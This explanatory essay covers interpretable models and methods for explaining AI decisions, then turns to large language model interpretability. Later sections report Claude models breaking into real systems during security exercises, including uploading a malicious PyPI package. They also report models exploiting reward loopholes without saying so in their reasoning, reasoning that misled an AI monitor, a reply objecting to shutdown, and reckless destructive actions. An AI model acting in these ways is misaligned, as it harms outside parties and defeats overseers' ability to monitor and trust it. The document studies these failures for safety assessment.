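The case for a system's safety has to rely heavily on performance evidence because nobody can understand how the model reaches its outputs. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should avoid this situation in high-stakes decisions by using interpretable models from the start.

She objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

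She also thinks complicated models make human error more likely. COMPAS, the proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, can use more than 130 pieces of information. If a clerk enters one of them wrongly, the mistake could affect a prisoner's parole, and the prisoner would struggle to find it. If the formula were as short as the engine alarm's, anyone could find the mistake by redoing the sum.

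Rudin disputes the common view that readable models sacrifice too much accuracy. She argues that quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that if there are many such models, at least one of them is probably simple. Developers who can read a model may also notice and correct errors in their data, which makes the next version more accurate.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

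The best evidence for Rudin comes from tabular data, in which each input is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a computer program found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
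- The person has more than three prior offences.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, but neither predicts reoffending very well, perhaps because so much depends on unrecorded events. When the data contain only a weak pattern, a simple model can capture most of it. Data from an engine with hundreds of sensors might contain much more for a complex model to find.

The pneumonia research is a harder test, and its results depend on which readable model the researchers used. In the 1990s project, logistic regression, a readable model, was less accurate than neural networks. Caruana and colleagues used a newer readable model that has a curve for each feature. On their pneumonia data, it did slightly better than a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. A developer who reports that readable models are less accurate may have tried only the weakest kind.

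Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing. ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that compares parts of photographs, lost little accuracy, but people can read only its last few steps. It is less opaque than an ordinary network but less readable than the engine alarm.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She also suggests a milder rule that would require anyone selling an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

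The milder rule would be useful to certifiers, who at present may never learn that there was a choice between an opaque system and a readable one. Suppose an opaque engine alarm catches 99.5% of faults and a readable one catches 99%. Out of 10,000 faults, the opaque alarm catches 50 more. The certifier could weigh those 50 faults against what the readable alarm's formula shows, such as the fact that a broken temperature sensor silences the alarm.

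### Readable models and the people who use them

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments to test whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in both cases.

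People who saw the formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its formula were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them, so they paid less attention to the apartment's unusual features.

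This is a problem for anyone who recommends readable models as an aid to operators. It applies less to certifiers, who can spend weeks on a formula and are looking for general weaknesses. A pilot with a shaking engine does not need to see 3V + 2T + P + 2VT, so it may be sensible to choose a readable model, let engineers and certifiers examine it thoroughly, and show the operator very little of it.

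London also worries that people who can read a model will be tempted to treat its associations as causes. A hospital manager who saw that a model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma might conclude that they needed less care. A readable model is therefore safest when its readers know the subject.

### Where each argument fits

The two alternatives suit different systems, mainly because of how often the systems fail and what their inputs are like.

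| System | Is performance evidence enough? | Can a readable model do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans | Often, if trials compare it with usual care and checks continue | Only in part, because its inputs are pixels |
| Risk score based on patient or loan records | Often for accuracy, but the test data can share the training data's faults | Usually |
| Driverless car | For common crashes, but not for rare situations or recent software changes | Not for recognising what the cameras see |
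| Engine alarm with a few sensors | Only if a missed fault would not be catastrophic | Yes |
| Large network that controls an aircraft in flight | No, because no trial is long enough | Only if a much smaller model can fly the aircraft as well |

Another reason performance evidence suits driverless cars better than aircraft controls is that cars can be introduced gradually. A company can start with a few cars in one city, and most of their mistakes will be survivable. It gathers more evidence as it adds cars, and a regulator can withdraw permission for one type of road without taking every car out of service. An airliner's control system, by contrast, has to be extremely reliable on its first passenger flight.

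Developers can also combine the two approaches by adding a readable rule to an opaque model. A driverless car, for example, could have a rule never to enter a lane closed by cones. Anyone could read the rule and check that the software obeys it. But an opaque network would still have to recognise the cones, and only tests could show how often it does so in the rain, at night or when half of them have fallen over.

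## Does the argument hold for large language models?

The engine alarm turns three readings into one score, whereas a large language model takes almost any text, called a prompt, and writes new text in reply. More than a billion people use AI, mostly for tasks where an unexplained mistake does little harm. But the same model that drafts a birthday message can summarise a patient's records or write software for a power grid.

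The case for explanation is in some ways stronger for large language models, because no specification could cover every prompt and one fault can appear in millions of conversations. But explanations are also harder to produce. These models have no fixed list of features and no single score to explain, and the same prompt can produce different answers.

Approval is harder too, because it normally covers a stated use and a general model has none. A certifier could still judge one use at a time, such as summarising engine maintenance logs. But this would not address harm a very capable model might cause outside any approved use.

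### Understanding models before relying on them

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand powerful models before relying on them. He points out that developers set the conditions under which a model learns but do not design the resulting mechanisms, so they cannot rule out that training has produced a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Asking the model would not settle the question, because a deceptive model could give a reassuring answer.

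He hopes for a check of a model's internals, something like a brain scan, that would very probably reveal such tendencies and many other flaws. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. In 2025 he expected reliable scans within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how it works.

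Amodei did not want the law to require scans yet, because the methods were too immature to know what to require. He preferred rules that make companies disclose their safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a country with a clear lead could give up some of it to let interpretability mature. He thought competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible if the US and China were level.

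Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought that studying models' internals was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now argues, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), that this view holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour. Interpretability tools make errors, and a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. Nanda doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people.

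Nanda still wants interpretability research, but as one layer of defence among several. Developers could also read a model's written reasoning, ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or give it staged opportunities to misbehave. These layers work best if they fail for different reasons.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it can test on current ones. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of something specific.

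### Changing the prompt

Feature-based methods can treat each word of a prompt as a feature, but the analyst has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the next word.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, get a number by running a classifier on the model's output. Suppose a model reads an engine's maintenance log and recommends grounding the aircraft in eight runs out of ten. If hiding one sentence about vibration cuts that to two, the sentence helps to explain the recommendation. Their method works as follows:

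1. Run the prompt several times, classify each output and combine the results into a score, such as the share of outputs that are toxic. Continue only if the score is above a chosen threshold.
2. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, run the new prompt the same number of times and score it. Repeat this for every word or sentence.
3. Any single replacement that brings the score below the threshold is an explanation.
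4. Combine the remaining words or sentences, trying small sets first, until there are enough explanations or time runs out.

The researchers tested this on two fairly small models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. In one test, the models wrote news stories from headlines. For "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", a classifier judged eight of OLMo's ten stories right-leaning. Hiding the word "Trump" reduced the count to zero, and hiding "to" reduced it to one.

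Goethals and colleagues call their explanations correct, but a score based on only ten runs can change a lot by chance. If a headline really produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time and hiding a word has no effect, the new score will still fall below their threshold of 5 in 10 about one time in six.

The results for groups of headlines are more convincing. The researchers took the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning stories and found 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for random ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms cut the rate to 31.4%. A developer could use such a list to decide what to test next.

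The evidence was weaker in a test of toxic output. New prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words taken at random from the worst prompts. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing each word of a 2,000-word document only ten times would take 20,000 runs. If a model tends toward one answer whatever the prompt, the search finds nothing, although that result suggests that the cause lies in the model.

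### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to trace the steps inside the network from the prompt to the answer, which prompt edits do not show. Amodei says that most single neurons in language models looked like a jumble of concepts, so researchers searched for combinations of neurons that each represent a single concept. They call these combinations features too, although they are patterns inside the network, not inputs. One such feature responds to hedging or hesitation.

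Anthropic researchers published the method in March 2025. It explains one prompt at a time:

1. Train a substitute network to imitate parts of the model using a large stock of internal features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Run the prompt and record which internal features are active. Where the substitute differs from the model, add a correction, called an error node, so that the two match.
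3. Hold the model's attention fixed. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and fixing it turns the links between internal features into simple sums.
4. Calculate each link. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection.
5. Remove the weak links and group internal features with similar meanings.
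6. Change an internal feature in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the graph is faithful, because they made the change inside the model itself.

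However, the graph does not show why the model paid attention to particular words, and each error node stands for a calculation that nobody has explained. The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic had found over 30 million internal features in one medium-sized model by 2025, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. A certifier who found no "deception" feature would therefore not have proof that the model does not deceive.

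### Tracing an answer to training documents

Influence functions can in principle trace a language model's answer to its training text, but for a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian in the formula would have more than 10²¹ entries. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to study models up to that size. They still could not check all the training text, so they searched a filtered selection of it.

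"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023) looked for the training passages that had most influenced a reply in which a model objected to being shut down. For a small model, these passages mostly shared phrases with the exchange, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they shared its themes, such as AI with a survival instinct. The influence was spread over many passages, so an investigator probably could not trace the reply to a single document.

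OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's training text for passages that match an answer word for word. The search takes seconds, but a match does not prove that the answer depended on that passage. Both methods require access to the training data, which most companies keep private.

### The model's own account

A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer. Many models now produce a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer or act. This reasoning is easy to read but may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, because the model generates it the same way it generates the answer.

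In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a Claude model's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match the attribution graph of its computation. The model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from Anthropic in 2025, describes a broader test. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

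Models are also unreliable when asked for counterfactuals about themselves, meaning changes to an input that would alter their answer. Mayne and colleagues found in 2025 that the changes models suggested were usually much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, the models often suggested one too small to alter their answer.

Nanda thinks written reasoning is more informative on very hard tasks, because a model probably has to write down intermediate steps to solve them. A model can use a hint without writing down such steps, so the hint tests may understate how useful written reasoning can be. But Anthropic found in 2026 that written reasoning can also mislead on long, difficult tasks.

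### Why Claude models attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to hack a fictional target and find a secret. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it.

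Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

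The investigators had full transcripts and could rerun the models. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in its reasoning for only 1%.

As a counterfactual test, they also edited the transcript, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then reasoned that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45%, much as before. It abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live host on the public internet. So the July explanation was not entirely wrong, but signs that the target was real were not enough to stop the model.

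The same method gave a different answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

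Opus 4.7 had already acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. The relevant question was whether the transcript made clear that the model had no permission.

The investigators could not establish whether Mythos 5's reasoning was sincere. They used a tool that turns a network's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the evidence only weakly suggestive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

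They also could not find a single cause in the training. They found milder examples of similarly biased reasoning there, but these did not become more common as training went on. Training a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle lowered its average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 10 is worst. This suggests a way to reduce the bias but does not show where it came from.

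A transcript that looks reassuring can mislead. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but when the investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors into concluding that the targets were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Yet in the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but a monitor should also judge the actions without it.

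### Explanation in release decisions

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's tests and risks. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Amodei's "brain scan" for models should give this kind of warning, but Anthropic released the model after judging its behaviour roughly comparable to an earlier model's.

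Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one trained without tasks that reward stopping at an obstacle. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In its account of the choice, Anthropic mentions behavioural tests and employees' preferences, but no explanation of how either version worked.

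A release decision can also rely on a comparison with an earlier model, but that comparison is only as reliable as the earlier model's assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic noted that it had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Six days later, it disclosed what Mythos 5 had done. Opus 5 was safer in later simulations of a similar exercise, taking severely harmful actions in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

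In its September card for the next Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The interpretability finding in June had not led to a higher rating.
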